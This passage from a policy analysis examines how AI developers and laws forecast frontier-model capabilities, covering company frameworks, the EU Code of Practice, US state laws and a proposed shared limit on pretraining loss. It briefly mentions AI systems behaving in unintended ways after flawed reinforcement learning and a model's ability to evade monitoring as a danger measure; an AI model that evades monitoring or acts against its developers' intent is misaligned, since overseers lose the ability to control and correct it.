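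All three companies have since revised these frameworks. Anthropic's October 2024 version kept the fourfold trigger and lengthened the other interval to six months of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation gains. It also replaced the fixed buffer with a requirement that staff informally forecast how likely further training and elicitation were to improve the results before the next round of tests. Google DeepMind's 2025 versions use an "alert threshold", which testers set low enough to warn that a model may reach a dangerous level before they test again. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

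These methods depend on forecasts, but most of the forecasts start from a model that is already trained and tested. In its first framework, OpenAI went further and promised to forecast how risks would develop, so that it would have time to prepare safeguards, but it didn't specify a method or an error range.

### What the law requires

The clearest forecasting duty in European law concerns computing power. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that the model will reach it. The developer therefore only has to predict how much computing power its training will use, which is far easier than predicting what the model will be able to do.

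Developers can voluntarily sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories define tiers of risk, then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. This is a forecast of when some future model will exceed that tier, not of what the next model will do.

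The Code also requires a "safety margin" when a developer judges whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for uncertainty from improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that people get around. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be, but it suggests considering how accurate similar past assessments were, which few other texts do.

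Most of the Code's other provisions require tests. Signatories run light evaluations at "trigger points" that they choose, such as a date, a level of training or inference compute, or a stage of development. Before release, they make a full assessment, eliciting the model's capabilities at least as well as a likely misuser could. They also normally update their report on their most capable models at least every six months. So the Code covers most of the measures that the historical cases support, but developers set nearly all the numbers.

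California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require them to forecast capabilities. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and will also require published frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of such developers, starting in 2028. If a company had made forecasts, an auditor could in principle compare them with the results.

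SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. This is in effect a crude capability forecast, because it uses compute to predict which models could be dangerous. But according to Kaplan's December post, as reported in the Chinese news article *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with far fewer. The threshold is therefore a poor way to identify frontier models, though Anthropic could still be subject to the law because of a larger model.

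### Pretraining loss as a shared limit

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed limits based on loss. Developers would agree on a loss level, together with other measurements, and would not cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman supported the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In December, Pachocki told MIT Technology Review, "We must establish a stopping point."

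Loss has two advantages as a threshold. Developers can forecast it accurately before they spend the money, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, so they would know whether a planned run was likely to cross the threshold. Loss also reflects better algorithms and data, which a compute threshold ignores. For this reason, a METR employee known as Tenobrus, speaking personally and quoted by Mowshowitz, called loss a much better basis than compute alone. A loss threshold would cover the efficient Claude models that fall below 10^26 operations.

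Kaplan welcomed the proposal. He values loss for forecasting, but had three objections to using it as a limit.

A limit based on loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. For instance, a rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5, at 0.876, but allowed o3, at 0.902, even though o3 scored 12 points higher on AECI.

His next objection is that developers could game the number. They could change the training setup or the test format to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable, and Kaplan thinks they would lose almost nothing by doing so. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite loss, because it assigns zero probability to every Z in the test text, but it could still be extremely capable. Outsiders would struggle to detect gaming, since each company measures loss on its own private code. Kaplan suggests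 that scrutiny from regulators might deter it.

Kaplan's last objection is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning. "That may be a more dangerous path," he writes. According to 凤凰网, his reasons are that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents in which AI behaved in ways nobody intended. oaoage adds that the post describes this evidence as preliminary and circumstantial.

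The objection about reinforcement learning is well supported by measured differences between models with the same loss, but the limit could still be useful. Ivanov estimates that, if his results for open models apply to the leading companies, capping loss could at most halve the pace of progress. His 95% interval runs from 35% to 75% of the original pace, and he remarks that halving the pace is better than doing nothing. The estimate comes from a period when companies could improve both stages of training. Under a cap, they would have more reason to work on the second stage, as Kaplan expects, so the slowdown could be smaller.

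Kaplan would add three measures to loss: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would combine them with a proposal from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a company wait for a period after training a new model before using frontier-advancing internal models to develop stronger AI. All three measures describe the danger better than loss does, but a developer can take them only once the model exists. To use them in deciding whether to begin a training run, it would have to forecast them, and nobody has published forecasts of them nearly as accurate as OpenAI's loss predictions.

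Others doubt that OpenAI's proposal would bind anyone. The two OpenAI essays name no outside verifier, whereas Kaplan's post includes evaluators who would work inside the companies. Downes (2026), in a commentary that shares the title of OpenAI's essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the plan a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too dismissive, because OpenAI proposes to stop at a measurable level, but the proposal cannot be enforced until companies agree on the level and the milestone.

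### Safety margins and their cost

A margin between the forecast and a danger threshold helps only if it covers the quantity that turns out to matter. Bravo's planners made cautious assumptions about fallout from one part of the cloud, but the dangerous debris came from another part. A margin in pretraining loss could fail the same way. A developer that kept every model's loss 0.05 above its limit would have no protection against a gain like o3's.

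A margin of fixed size also gives less warning when progress speeds up. Lowering the loss by 0.02 would take about 11 months at the pace METR measured for OpenAI's models before February 2026, but about seven weeks at the later pace. A company that needs several months to build safeguards would have to widen its margin after such an acceleration, probably before anyone was sure the acceleration was real.

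Wide margins slow developers down. Altman and Brockman write that pausing training and evaluation of their most capable models in September 2026 came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI." If only one developer adopts a wide margin, others can overtake it and the risk may not fall at all, which is the main reason both OpenAI and Anthropic want shared measures. Delay also postpones benefits, which Altman and Brockman say include faster scientific discovery, new treatments and stronger cyber defence.

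The strongest argument Pachocki sees for continuing quickly is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and protect against rogue agents in real time (quoted in Willison, 2026). If the danger comes from somebody else's model, a developer that holds back its own could leave people less safe. Pachocki adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness." The argument is convenient for a company that sells AI, and it works only if the defensive model is safe enough to use, which is the question the margin was supposed to address.

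A forecast can also be too cautious. A predicted range of 0 to 100% on a benchmark can never be wrong, but nobody can plan with it. If a company treats every new model as potentially dangerous, its staff may stop taking warnings seriously, and it will put effort into safeguards that some models don't need.

The Castle task force assumed one yield when planning how to protect equipment and another when planning how to protect people. A developer could likewise base its computing budget on its central forecast and its containment measures on the upper end of the range, which would limit the extra caution to decisions where mistakes are hardest to undo.
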